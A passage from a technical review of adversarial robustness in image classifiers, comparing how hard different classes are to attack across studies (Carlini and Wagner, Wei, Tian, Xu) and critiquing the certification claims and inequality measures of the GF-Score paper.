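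Guaranteed figures are much harder to obtain. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation of the local Lipschitz constant in two common norms, one of them L-infinity. Their exact method can take exponential time, and they don't expect it to work for the largest image classifiers. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, instead calculated upper bounds on the constant. These give guaranteed lower bounds on the minimal perturbation, though the lower bounds may be very low. Their method works on large networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16. A recent survey, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), describes CLEVER as scalable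 and often close to the true value, but without a formal certificate.

A guaranteed lower limit on the distance to the boundary can still settle some comparisons between inputs. Suppose an attack changes one image's label with a change of 0.3, and a guarantee rules out any error within 0.5 of another image. The first image is closer to the boundary, and no better attack can reverse that order. Comparing two lower limits doesn't show which image is closer, because one limit may be much further below the true distance than the other.

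### Predicting the wrong class from distances between classes

Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tried to predict which wrong classes a model would output under attack. They assumed that attacks push inputs into neighbouring classes, so that the distances between classes would reveal the likely targets. They group the data points by the model's predicted labels and compare four class distances:

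- the distance between class centres after t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions
- the Euclidean distance between class centres in the full space
- the same Euclidean distance, adjusted for the angle between the centres
- the hopping distance, which links each data point to its nearest neighbours and counts the links from a point to the other class

Wei and colleagues found it much easier to turn a 9 into a 7 than a 7 into a 9. The three distances based on centres can't explain this because they are the same in both directions, but the average hopping distance can differ by direction.

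Pan and colleagues introduce a "forbidden distance" and claim that an attack can't succeed beyond it. They calculate it from the average hopping distance in the training data. Their adversarial map is a graph that links two classes if they are no farther apart than the forbidden distance. For each source class, they give every possible wrong class a probability that falls as its distance from the source grows. They then add up each target's probabilities across the source classes and select the k targets with the highest totals.

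For the classes on a line, if all classes are linked and the probabilities are inversely proportional to the distances between centres, an input from A has a 75% chance of becoming B and a 25% chance of becoming C. Summed over all sources, the probabilities are 1.07 for A, 1.35 for B and 0.58 for C, so B is the most susceptible target. B was also the easiest class to enter by average distance, although A and C were tied on that measure.

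Pan and colleagues preferred the hopping distance because it reduced the entropy of the predictions the most. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible outcomes. Unequal probabilities have lower entropy than equal ones, so a distance can do well on this test by producing confident predictions, even if they are wrong.

The team tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They used one attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. With k = 4, they report these accuracies for predicting the susceptible targets:

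| Dataset and network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 55.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, simplified AlexNet | 94.4% |

The paper doesn't explain how it calculates accuracy. If accuracy is the share of errors that fall in the four selected classes, four classes picked at random would score 40% on average when errors are spread evenly. By that measure, the MNIST result is only modestly better than chance, while the CIFAR-10 results are far better. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In their two-dimensional plot, the MNIST classes were clearly separated and the CIFAR-10 classes overlapped. Nearly all the MNIST classes were also susceptible.

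The CIFAR-10 figures could also reflect the choice of attack. If a one-step attack sends most images to the same few classes, a fixed list of four targets can score highly even if distance matters little. A fairer test would compare the distance method with a list of the most common wrong classes from an earlier set of attacks. The attack also missed successful changes at some budgets. One picture of a frog was classified as a "deer" at a budget of 0.1 but as a "frog" again at 0.2, even though the larger budget permits the same change. Pan and colleagues justify using a single attack by noting that adversarial examples often fool several models, but this doesn't show that other attacks would favour the same classes.

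### Can attacks reach only neighbouring classes?

Pan and colleagues claim that an attack succeeds only within the forbidden distance. As evidence, they show that the average hopping distance between the original and wrong classes stayed below it at every budget they tested. But an average can stay below a limit that individual cases exceed. For example, four attacks with distances of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an average of 2, but one of them exceeds a limit of 3. Pan and colleagues also offer a proof that attacks reach only neighbours on the map, but the proof assumes the same claim about the forbidden distance.

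Targeted attacks contradict the claim as a general rule, because they can reach more distant classes, though doing so may take a larger change. In their first trial, Papernot and colleagues had already turned every digit into every other digit. Weng and colleagues report 100% success on all 11 of their networks, even when the target was the least likely class. On ResNet-50, reaching the least likely class took an L2 change about 3.6 times as large as reaching the runner-up.

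A particular attack and budget can have a limit, as they did for some digit pairs in Wei and colleagues' experiment. A larger budget or a better attack would move that limit, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

The assumption is more plausible for untargeted attacks, which can stop at the first wrong class they reach. Even then, the nearest class depends on the input. On the line, B's centre is closer to A's centre than to C's, so the map predicts that attacked inputs from B will usually be classified as A. But an input from B at 3.5 needs to move only 0.5 to be classified as C, and 2.5 to be classified as A.

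## Does the ranking of classes change with the attack, the norm or the model?

The digit experiment gave an early sign that the choice of attack matters. Papernot and colleagues ran one version of their attack that brightens pixels and another that darkens them. Darkening reached its target in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, compared with about 97% for brightening. Successful darkening attempts changed slightly fewer pixels on average (3.62% of the image, against 4.02% for brightening), but that average excludes the failed attempts, which were more than a third of the total. The researchers suggest that darkening removes information the network needs to recognise any digit, including the target.

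The paper gives only overall figures for the darkening attack. A breakdown by class pair would have helped show how much of the hardness matrix comes from the digits and how much from the rule that pixels can only get brighter.

### What adding ink could do by itself

The digits on a digital clock show how such a rule could affect a ranking. Each digit lights some of seven bars. By lighting more bars, a digit can become any other digit that contains all of its own bars. The two bars of a 1 also appear in 0, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9, so a 1 can become six other digits, but no digit can become a 1. An 8 uses all seven bars, so every digit can become an 8 and an 8 can't become anything else. The table compares these counts with the digits that stood out in the 2015 experiment:

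| Digit | Digits it can become | Digits that can become it | 2015 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Hard source, easy target |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | Easy source, hard target |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Hard source |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | Easy source, hard target |
| 8 | 0 | 9 | Hard source, easy target |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | Easy source, easy target |

The counts match the experiment fairly well, except that they imply 9 is a hard source and that 2 and 5 are as hard to produce as 1. If an attacker could only switch bars off, the two columns of counts would swap. The digits 1, 2 and 5 would then tie as the hardest sources, and 8 would be the hardest target.

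This is an untested inference from a toy example. An attack doesn't need to draw a convincing digit to fool a network. In their first trial, Papernot and colleagues got every digit misclassified as every other digit only by brightening pixels. Restricting the attack to brightening could make some pairs harder, but it doesn't make any impossible.

Carlini and Wagner observed something that supports the idea. Their digit network labels an all-black image as a 1 and an all-white image as an 8, so an attacker who kept darkening pixels would end up with a 1 from any starting image, and one who kept brightening them would end up with an 8. But these are two extreme images on one network, and an attack normally stops long before it reaches either.

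The results of Wei and colleagues fit less well. Their saliency-map attack also only brightened pixels, yet 0 was its hardest target. They found 1 to be the easiest source under the fast gradient sign method too, although that attack can also darken pixels. Perhaps a 1 is easy to turn into something else whether or not the attack can darken pixels. The comparison doesn't fully test this, however, because most of a digit image is black background, which both attacks can only brighten.

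### The easiest and hardest targets under three norms

To test a proposed defence against adversarial examples, Carlini and Wagner developed attacks that look for small changes directly. For an image x and a change δ, their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ)

Here f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's logit, or zero once the target's logit is the highest. The constant c sets the weight on reaching the target class relative to keeping the change small, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still produces the target class. It also starts from several random points near the image, which makes a poor solution less likely.

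Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack runs their L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, restores that pixel to its original value and excludes it from later runs. It stops when changing the remaining pixels is no longer enough to cause the misclassification. The saliency-map attack instead adds pixels to the set it changes. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack penalises any change above a limit and lowers the limit until the attack fails.

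They attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset and recorded the change needed for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target. These are the average sizes:

| Dataset and attack | Easiest | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 (pixels) | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| MNIST, saliency map (pixels) | 20 | 56 | 180 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
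| CIFAR-10, L0 (pixels) | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

Carlini and Wagner's attacks always succeeded, while the saliency-map attack reached the hardest target for 98% of images. On MNIST, the choice of target affected the number of changed pixels more than the size of the change in the L2 or L-infinity norm. The hardest target needed almost four times as many changed pixels as the easiest, but only about twice as large a change in the other two norms.

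The table doesn't show whether the norms rank the classes in the same order. Carlini and Wagner chose the easiest and hardest targets separately for each image and norm, so the averages mix different classes. The hardest target might be a 6 for one image and a 0 for another.

In a set of examples with one image per digit, Carlini and Wagner describe turning a 7 into a 6 as the worst case for both the L0 and the L-infinity attack. It was also one of the few L2 attacks with a visible change. Wei and colleagues' saliency-map attack never turned a 7 into a 6, although they had 1,028 images of a 7. This pair seems to be hard in several norms and on different networks, though Carlini and Wagner's evidence comes from a single image.

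### How a weak attack exaggerates hardness

On MNIST, the saliency-map attack changed 2.4 times as many pixels as Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack for the easiest target and 5.5 times as many for the hardest. It therefore overstated the difficulty of every kind of target, and made the hardest look 9 times as difficult as the easiest rather than about 4 times. A cap on distortion would make this worse. The 2015 experiment allowed 112 changed pixels, far more than the 33 that the better attack needed for the hardest target, but fewer than the 180 that the saliency-map attack used on average for that target.

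A weak attack can also make it look impossible to turn one class into another. Wei and colleagues' saliency-map attack almost never turned a 1 into a 0, and their iterative gradient sign attack failed on all 1,135 images of a 1. Carlini and Wagner reached every target class from every MNIST image in all three norms. They used a different network, but even their version of the iterative gradient sign attack always succeeded once they searched for a suitable size of change. Wei and colleagues' failures may therefore be due more to the attack's settings than to the digits.

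Some attacks fail because the gradients (the slopes that they follow) give them little guidance. Carlini and Wagner tested several definitions of f with the same search method, including one that compares logits and one that compares probabilities in the same way. On MNIST they obtained these results, with average L2 changes that cover successful attempts only:

| Target | Success with logits | Average change | Success with probabilities | Average change |
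|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 100% | 1.94 | 80% | 4.55 |
| Random | 100% | 3.47 | 44% | 3.22 |
| Hardest | 100% | 6.03 | 18% | 2.93 |

With probabilities, the hardest targets appear to be the closest, because the average change includes only successful attempts and most attempts to reach these targets failed. Ranking the three kinds of target by average change alone would reverse their order of difficulty.

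Probabilities are a poor guide for an attack because a confident network gives the target class a probability close to zero, and small changes to the image barely raise it. For a similar objective function, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. This could distort a ranking of classes. If a network is more confident about 0s than about 7s, its gradients will be smaller around the 0s, and an attack that uses probabilities may fail on them more often even if both classes are equally close to the boundary.

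Defensive distillation shows how much the measured difficulty can depend on the attack. This defence trains a second network on the probabilities from a first one. It reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks still succeeded every time. On MNIST, their average L2 change for a random target was 2.2 on the distilled network, compared with 1.76 on the ordinary one. The images were only slightly farther from the boundary, although the older attacks' results had made them look almost impossible to misclassify.

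Even a stronger attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change needed to cross the boundary. For the easiest CIFAR-10 target in the L-infinity norm, the repeated-step gradient sign attack needed an average change of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

### Two attacks on the same digits

A weak attack can exaggerate differences between classes without changing their order. Wei and colleagues ran two very different attacks on networks with their default settings. One was an untargeted, one-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, and the other was the targeted saliency-map attack, which counts changed pixels. The success rates for each source digit, averaged over targets for the saliency map, were as follows:

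| Source digit | One-step attack | Saliency-map attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 53.4% |
| 9 | 99.1% | 40.3% |
| 6 | 95.9% | 35.4% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 27.3% |
| 0 | 94.2% | 25.2% |
| 7 | 88.3% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 86.5% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 84.2% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 11.2% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 7.6% |

(Wei and colleagues give 12.0% as the saliency-map average for 5, but their nine figures for that digit average 20.0%.)

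The two attacks rank the source digits in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is good evidence that the order of the source classes doesn't depend entirely on the attack or the norm. But both attacks used the same test images, so an unusually easy set of 9s, for example, would have raised the success rate for 9 in both columns.

The attacks agree less about which wrong digits are easy to produce. The share of images that the one-step attack sent to each wrong digit has a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the saliency map's success rate for that target. Both attacks often produced a 2 or an 8 and seldom produced a 0, a 1 or a 6. But the results can be opposite for individual pairs of original and wrong digits. The one-step attack sent 69.1% of 0s to 5 and only 6.7% to 2, while the saliency map turned 97.0% of 0s into 2s and only 14.7%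 into 5s.

Part of the difference comes from whether the attack is targeted. An untargeted attack can send each image to only one wrong class, so the more images it sends to 5, the fewer are left for the other digits. A targeted attack tries each class separately and could reach all of them with the same image. The class reached can also change with the step size. In one example, the one-step attack turned a 1 into a 7 at a budget of 0.1 and into an 8 at 0.2.

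### Changing the network

Wei and colleagues also ran the same saliency-map attack on networks trained for 1, 10 or 30 passes through the data. The digit 1 was among the easiest sources for all three networks, but the other results changed. After 10 passes, the easiest sources were 1 and 9 and the easiest targets were 2, 3 and 8. After 30 passes, the easiest sources were 1 and 6 and the easiest targets were 2, 4 and 5.

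Changing the number of features in the first four layers had a smaller effect. With half the usual number, the digits 2 and 3 were the easiest targets, and with double the number, 2 and 8 were. The software framework used for training also seemed to matter. Under the one-step attack, the three most vulnerable source digits were very different between networks built with Caffe and those built with Torch.

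These comparisons don't separate the effect of a setting from chance variation between training runs. If two networks were each trained for 10 passes from different random starting points, 6 might be easier to attack than 9 in one network and harder in the other. To find out how much of the change comes from the setting, researchers would have to train several networks with each setting.

Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, did repeat the training. They measured the class distance for each pair of digits as the average L2 change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed. They call this adversarial distance, but it differs from the 2015 score of that name. They attacked 100 images of each digit and averaged the distances for each target digit. Doing this for every network would have taken too much computation,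 so they chose the image of each digit whose distances were closest to its class averages and tested other networks on only these ten images.

For the basic LeNet, the average distance over all class pairs was 2.28, with the closest pair at 1.21 and the farthest at 3.84. Across 100 such networks, the standard deviation was only 0.03 for the average distance, 0.10 for the smallest and 0.09 for the largest. The gap between the closest and farthest pairs is therefore much larger than the variation between training runs.

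Design choices moved these figures further. The average distance fell to 1.60 when the network's filters moved two pixels at a time instead of one, and rose to 2.63 when the researchers randomly removed half of the input pixels during training. But these figures summarise all the pairs together, so their small standard deviations don't prove that the ranking was stable. The smallest and largest distances could stay the same even if they belonged to different pairs.

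Another weakness is that a single image represents each class, so a change in that image's position would look like a change in the whole class. An image of a 4 that is typical for one network may lie unusually close to the boundary in another. Burkard and Lagesse found that the distances from these ten images looked similar to the averages over 100 images per class, but they made this comparison on the network they had used to choose the images.

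### Classes in satellite images

Evidence from digits may not carry over to tasks in which a model makes several predictions at once. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) studied models that compare two images of the same place taken at different times, label the land cover in each and mark the areas that have changed. They tested six models on four datasets, using untargeted attacks with an L-infinity budget on one image or both.

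Yu and colleagues report that the kinds of error an attack causes depend on both the class and the dataset. An attack may hide a real change, create a false one or give a changed area the wrong land-cover label. The labels can be badly wrong while the model still marks the changed areas fairly accurately. A land-cover class could therefore look robust if researchers check only where the model detects change, but weak if they also check its labels.

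They also found that perturbations made for one model were much less effective on another. Researchers who compare classes using perturbations made for a different model will therefore tend to underestimate how vulnerable the classes are. If some classes' perturbations transfer better than others', the ranking will also change.

### What a comparable measurement must report

Some rankings seem to stay the same across models. In CIFAR-10, for example, "cat" is repeatedly the weakest class. To establish this for other classes, researchers need to report enough detail to rule out differences in measurement.

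Studies that compare classes should give each class's accuracy before the attack. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate, so about a fifth of the images needed no change to produce an error. The average L2 change for the easiest target was 0.17 with those images counted as zeros, so the correctly labelled images needed about 0.21. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner avoided these zeros by attacking only images that the network had labelled correctly.

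The number of images also limits how reliably classes can be ranked. With 100 attempts for a class pair, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 attempts, the margin is about 3 points. Wei and colleagues used more than enough images to show that turning a 9 into a 7 was easier than the reverse on their network, where the success rates differed by more than 70 points, but too few to establish that 1 is an easier source than 9 under the one-step attack, where the rates differed by only 0.4 points.

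Measuring attack success at a single budget can hide large differences between classes. When Wei and colleagues repeated small gradient sign steps, the success rate after one step ranged from 2.6% for images of a 2 to 32.5% for images of a 1. After five steps, the rate for every digit was between 92.4% and 99.8%, so the classes looked almost equally vulnerable. Reporting success rates at several budgets, or the full distribution of minimal perturbations, would show both results. Researchers also need to report how many attempts failed for each pair of classes.

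The description of the attack should state the norm, whether the attack can both raise and lower pixel values, and whether it uses logits or probabilities. Researchers can then add a stronger attack and check whether the order of the classes changes. If the stronger attack finds much smaller perturbations for one class but not for the others, the first attack probably searched poorly around that class.

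Finally, a claim about classes in general needs several training runs and more than one kind of network, with the ranking of classes or pairs reported for each. An average over the networks could hide differences between their rankings.

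## Which classes are weakest in models trained to resist attack?

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to attack, but it protects some classes far better than others. On CIFAR-10, "cat" usually has the lowest robust accuracy and "automobile" the highest, an order that is fairly consistent across studies. Whether robust accuracy is less equal across classes in stronger models depends on how one measures inequality.

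### The first findings

A classifier can label all its classes about equally well and still leave one of them much closer to the decision boundary than the rest. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) illustrated this with three classes of randomly generated points. Later that year, two teams showed that adversarial training leaves large differences of this kind between classes of real images.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so a shortage of examples can't explain the differences. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD) at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. These are the accuracies for the two classes with the most errors under ordinary training and the two with the fewest:

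| Class | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

On unaltered images, the accuracy gap between car and cat was 9.5 points with ordinary training and 28.7 points with adversarial training. Under attack, the adversarially trained model had a gap of 48.4 points. The paper's text gives slightly higher accuracies for cat than those used here.

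The ordinary network's robust accuracy was 0% for every class, though a smaller budget might have shown differences between classes. Accuracy on unaltered images is therefore more informative for comparing the two training methods than robust accuracy at this budget.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports gaps of a similar size. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class was about 9 points below the average of 92.9%. With adversarial training, it was about 30 points below an average of 78.9%. When the adversarially trained network was attacked, its average accuracy was 48.8%, and its accuracy on the worst class was more than 30 points lower.

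The team also tested whether different networks are weakest on the same classes. They compared the pattern of class accuracies between networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. It was above 0.93 between network designs on CIFAR-10, and above 0.92 between five adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Changing the optimiser or the learning schedule made even less difference. These figures describe accuracy on unaltered images, so they don't directly show that the order of robust accuracies is stable. The order on unaltered images can differ from the order under attack. The weakest class was cat under attack, but dog under most natural corruptions, such as frost or pixelation.

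### Twenty combinations of defence and attack

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, supplied the missing test for robust accuracy. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with four defences and ran five attacks on each. The defences were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and three variants of it, TRADES, MART and HE. These are the robust accuracies, in percent, under PGD:

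| Class | Mądry | TRADES | MART | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8 | 67.8 | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| Automobile | 71.6 | 80.6 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| Bird | 39.1 | 37.8 | 45.1 | 41.0 |
| Cat | 25.3 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 34.5 |
| Deer | 36.7 | 40.6 | 37.7 | 47.9 |
| Dog | 38.6 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 51.5 |
| Frog | 57.4 | 59.3 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| Horse | 59.5 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
| Ship | 63.1 | 71.8 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
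| Truck | 66.8 | 65.6 | 69.5 | 73.2 |
| All classes | 52.1 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 60.7 |

Automobile had the highest robust accuracy and cat the lowest in all 20 combinations of defence and attack. Some margins were tiny. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack on TRADES, cat scored 38.5% and bird 39.0%, too close to tell apart with 1,000 test images per class. But cat would be very unlikely to come last every time if it were no weaker than the others. The order of the classes in between varied more. Under PGD, deer was second-weakest for two of the defences and bird for the other two.

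Tian and colleagues report that the variance in accuracy between CIFAR-10 classes is 28 times as large with adversarial training as with ordinary training, and the range five times as large. These ratios are consistent, because variance is in squared units and the square root of 28 is about 5.3. A fifth of the 46-point range for Mądry's defence is about 9 points, close to the gap that Xu and colleagues found on unaltered images with ordinary training. The fivefold ratio therefore probably compares accuracy under attack with accuracy on unaltered images. If so, the increase comes partly from the attack and partly from the training.

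The gap was 6 points on MNIST, where overall robust accuracy was above 95%, and reached 40 to 50 points on four other datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it reached 80 points among 12 classes picked at random. The usual ImageNet test set has only 50 images per class, so the figure for a single class could easily be off by more than 10 points.

Stronger attacks tend to widen the gap between classes. Moving from a one-step attack to PGD lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry's defence by 9.6 points for automobile and 16.2 points for cat. Tian and colleagues then modified PGD to multiply the logits by a constant before the softmax step. PGD can become less effective when a network gives several wrong classes similar probabilities, because it pushes the image towards all of them at once. Multiplying the logits concentrates the push on the most probable wrong class.

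With a multiplier of 50, the new attack cut HE's robust accuracy from 47.9% to 23.0% for deer, but only from 70.5% to 66.9% for horse. Deer had higher robust accuracy than bird under PGD, but was 10 points lower under the new attack. PGD had searched poorly around the deer images, so it ranked the two classes in the wrong order. Cat was still the weakest class, at 17.6%.

The cat class may be weak partly because of the backgrounds in its photographs. Tian and colleagues noticed that the cat pictures most resistant to attack had plain white backgrounds, so they replaced the backgrounds of all 1,000 cat test images with white. Robust accuracy for cat rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while accuracy without an attack rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. The network labelled 136 attacked cats as dogs, down from 254. The team changed only the cat pictures, so other classes might gain as much from a white background.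 The network may also have learned to associate white backgrounds with cats.

### How GF-Score rates a class

Attacking every image takes a lot of computation. Li, Chen and Ho proposed a score in 2023 that needs only the model's ordinary outputs, and *GF-Score*, posted in April 2026, splits that score by class. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, report times of 0.007 to 0.038 seconds per image, compared with 3.6 to 61 seconds for AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks. The score for a class takes four steps:

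1. Run the model on an image and convert its logits into outputs between 0 and 1.
2. Subtract the highest output for any wrong class from the output for the true class. This is the confidence margin. If it is negative, the model is wrong, and the margin counts as 0.
3. Multiply the margin by √(π/2), or about 1.253.
4. Average the results over all images of the class.

If the output is 0.7 for the true class and 0.3 for the strongest wrong class, the margin is 0.4 and the image's score is 0.50. The maximum score is 1.253. For CIFAR-10, the outputs come from a sigmoid function, which converts each logit separately, so they don't have to add up to 1. For ImageNet, they come from softmax.

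*GF-Score* then summarises the class scores of a model with four measures:

- The Robustness Disparity Index is the highest class score minus the lowest.
- The Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient adapts a measure of income inequality. It is the average absolute difference between the scores of two classes, over all pairs, divided by twice the average score. A value of 0 means that all classes are equal.
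- Worst-Case Class Robustness is the lowest class score.
- The Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score is the average score minus a chosen fraction of the range. The paper uses one half.

The paper applies these measures to 17 CIFAR-10 models and 5 ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences by accuracy under AutoAttack. Cat has the lowest score in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and dog in the other 4. Automobile has the highest score in 10, horse in 5 and truck in 2.

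### Does the score guarantee a distance?

*GF-Score* calls its results certified, meaning that a class score is a guaranteed lower limit on the average L2 change needed to cause an error. A confidence margin alone can't guarantee this, because it doesn't measure how steeply the model's outputs change with the input.

Suppose a two-class model has a logit gap equal to 1,000 times the distance to its boundary. An image at a distance of 0.01 has a gap of 10, which softmax turns into a margin of almost 1. The image's score is then about 1.25, or 125 times its true distance. If every image lies at this distance, the average score is also 125 times too large.

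Li and colleagues try to derive the missing limit from a theorem about random noise. If the value of any function ranging between 0 and 1 is replaced at each point with its average under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 around that point, the averaged function can't change by more than √(2/π), or about 0.80, per unit of distance. Dividing a margin by this limit is the same as multiplying it by about 1.253, the constant in the score.

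The noise in the argument comes from a generative model, which turns a vector of random Gaussian numbers into an artificial image. The theorem limits how fast the average margin changes as that vector shifts, but an attacker changes the pixels of the finished image. The proof applies the same limit to pixel changes without showing that it holds for them, and for generators in general it doesn't. The theorem also covers only a single change applied to all images, whereas an attacker can choose a different change for each image.

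Another problem with the certificate is that dividing all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, changes the score but not the predictions or the distances to the boundary. With softmax outputs, the score of every correctly labelled image approaches 1.253 as the temperature approaches 0, however close the image is to the boundary. With sigmoid outputs, the score approaches 0 instead if the image's two highest logits have the same sign.

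The choice of output function can reverse a ranking of models. Li and colleagues tried four functions, setting the temperature for each to match the results of an attack as closely as possible. The rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.90 for the best function and –0.50 for the worst. *GF-Score* chooses the temperature that best matches the models' accuracy on unaltered images, so it doesn't need an attack. This gives a correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't turn the margins into distances.

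As evidence for the guarantee, Li and colleagues compared the scores of 20 generated images with the changes that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on one adversarially trained model. Every score was below the attack's figure, and the average score for each of the 17 CIFAR-10 models was too. These results are consistent with the guarantee but can't confirm it, because the attack gives only an upper bound on the distance. The outputs of adversarially trained models probably change more gently than those of ordinary ones, so their scores may often be below the true distance even if the guarantee doesn't hold.

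The class scores in *GF-Score* also seem to come from real photographs. The paper mentions both the standard test set and generated images, but its model averages are within about 0.01 of those Li and colleagues obtained from test photographs. One model, for example, averages 0.465, the same as on test photographs, compared with 0.507 on generated images. Photographs aren't generated from Gaussian vectors, so the theorem wouldn't apply to these scores even if the rest of the proof were sound.

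Without the guarantee, a class score is an average confidence margin multiplied by 1.253, but it may still rank classes usefully. Li and colleagues checked this for groups of generated faces on DeepFace, a face-analysis system. Faces with glasses had the lowest score and the lowest accuracy under attack, and young faces were second-lowest on both. *GF-Score* compares its model averages with accuracy under attack but reports no such comparison for single classes.

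The class scores in *GF-Score* match attack results for cat and automobile but match less well for dog. Dog is among the two lowest-scoring classes in 13 of the 17 models, whereas Tian and colleagues never found it among the two weakest under PGD. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) likewise names cat and deer as the most vulnerable classes of a CIFAR-10 network under PGD. The difference may be partly because a network often gives dog and cat similar probabilities, which lowers the margin for both. The studies also used different models and norms. The CIFAR-10 models in *GF-Score* come from an L2 ranking, while Tian and colleagues used another norm to limit the change an attack could make.

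### Cat, dog and the margin of error

*GF-Score* calculates that, with 1,000 images per class, all ten CIFAR-10 class scores are within 0.069 of their true values with 95% probability. Two scores can be off in opposite directions, so the cat and dog scores would have to differ by more than 0.138 to show which class is weaker. The largest difference in the 17 models is 0.118, so by this error bound the paper's data don't settle the order in any single model.

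That bound is very cautious because it allows for the widest possible spread of scores. Scores can't be negative, so a class with a low average can't have a wide spread. With this limit on the spread, the 95% margin for the gap between cat and dog is about 0.05 or less. Cat is then clearly below dog in ten models. In the other seven, which include all four models in which dog came last, the gap is at most 0.015 and could be chance. The results are therefore good evidence that cat is weaker than dog in many models, and there is no clear evidence that dog is weaker in any.

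The 17 models are not independent, however, because they come from ten research teams, one of which contributed four. *GF-Score* attributes the pattern to the data because the pattern appears across many training methods. But the models all use adversarial training, so their agreement can't separate the effect of the data from that of adversarial training.

The ImageNet scores are much less certain. With 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, the paper's formula gives an error of about 0.41 per class, a third of the scale. Two of the five models score 0.000 on the same class. A margin counts as 0 when the model is already wrong, so this score means that both models mislabel nearly all the images of that class even without an attack, though *GF-Score* interprets it as a lack of certified robustness.

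### Are stronger models less equal?

*GF-Score* also concludes that more robust models tend to have larger differences between classes. This is true of the range. Across the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the rank correlation between the average score and the range is 0.90. But the correlation between the average score and the Gini coefficient, calculated from the same results, is –0.81. If RobustBench accuracy is used as the measure of strength instead, the correlations are 0.60 for the range and –0.67 for the Gini coefficient. These four models show how the measures come apart:

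| Model | Average score | Lowest class | Highest class | Range | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin WRN, extra data | 0.526 | 0.335 (cat) | 0.654 (automobile) | 0.319 | 0.105 |
| Augustin 2020 | 0.488 | 0.218 (cat) | 0.652 (automobile) | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Engstrom 2019 | 0.126 | 0.024 (dog) | 0.258 (truck) | 0.234 | 0.327 |
| Wu 2020 | 0.105 | 0.047 (dog) | 0.158 (horse and truck) | 0.111 | 0.194 |

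The first model has a wider gap between its highest and lowest class scores than Engstrom 2019, so its classes are less equal by that measure. They are more equal by ratio, because its highest score is only about twice its lowest, compared with almost 11 times in Engstrom 2019. The first model's weakest class also scores higher than Engstrom 2019's strongest class.

The range grows partly because the scores themselves are larger. If every class score doubled, the range would double too, but the Gini coefficient would stay the same. A model that is more confident about everything will therefore tend to have both a higher average and a wider range. The range also rises across the five ImageNet models, from 1.13 in the model with the lowest average score to 1.23 in the model with the highest, while the Gini coefficient falls from 0.45 to 0.30.

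Relative measures also have a weakness, because the result can depend on whether one compares error rates or accuracies. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the error rate for cat on unaltered images was 6.3 times that for car with ordinary training and 5.7 times with adversarial training, so by this measure the classes became slightly more equal. But the ratio of car's accuracy to cat's rose from 1.11 to 1.44, which makes them less equal.

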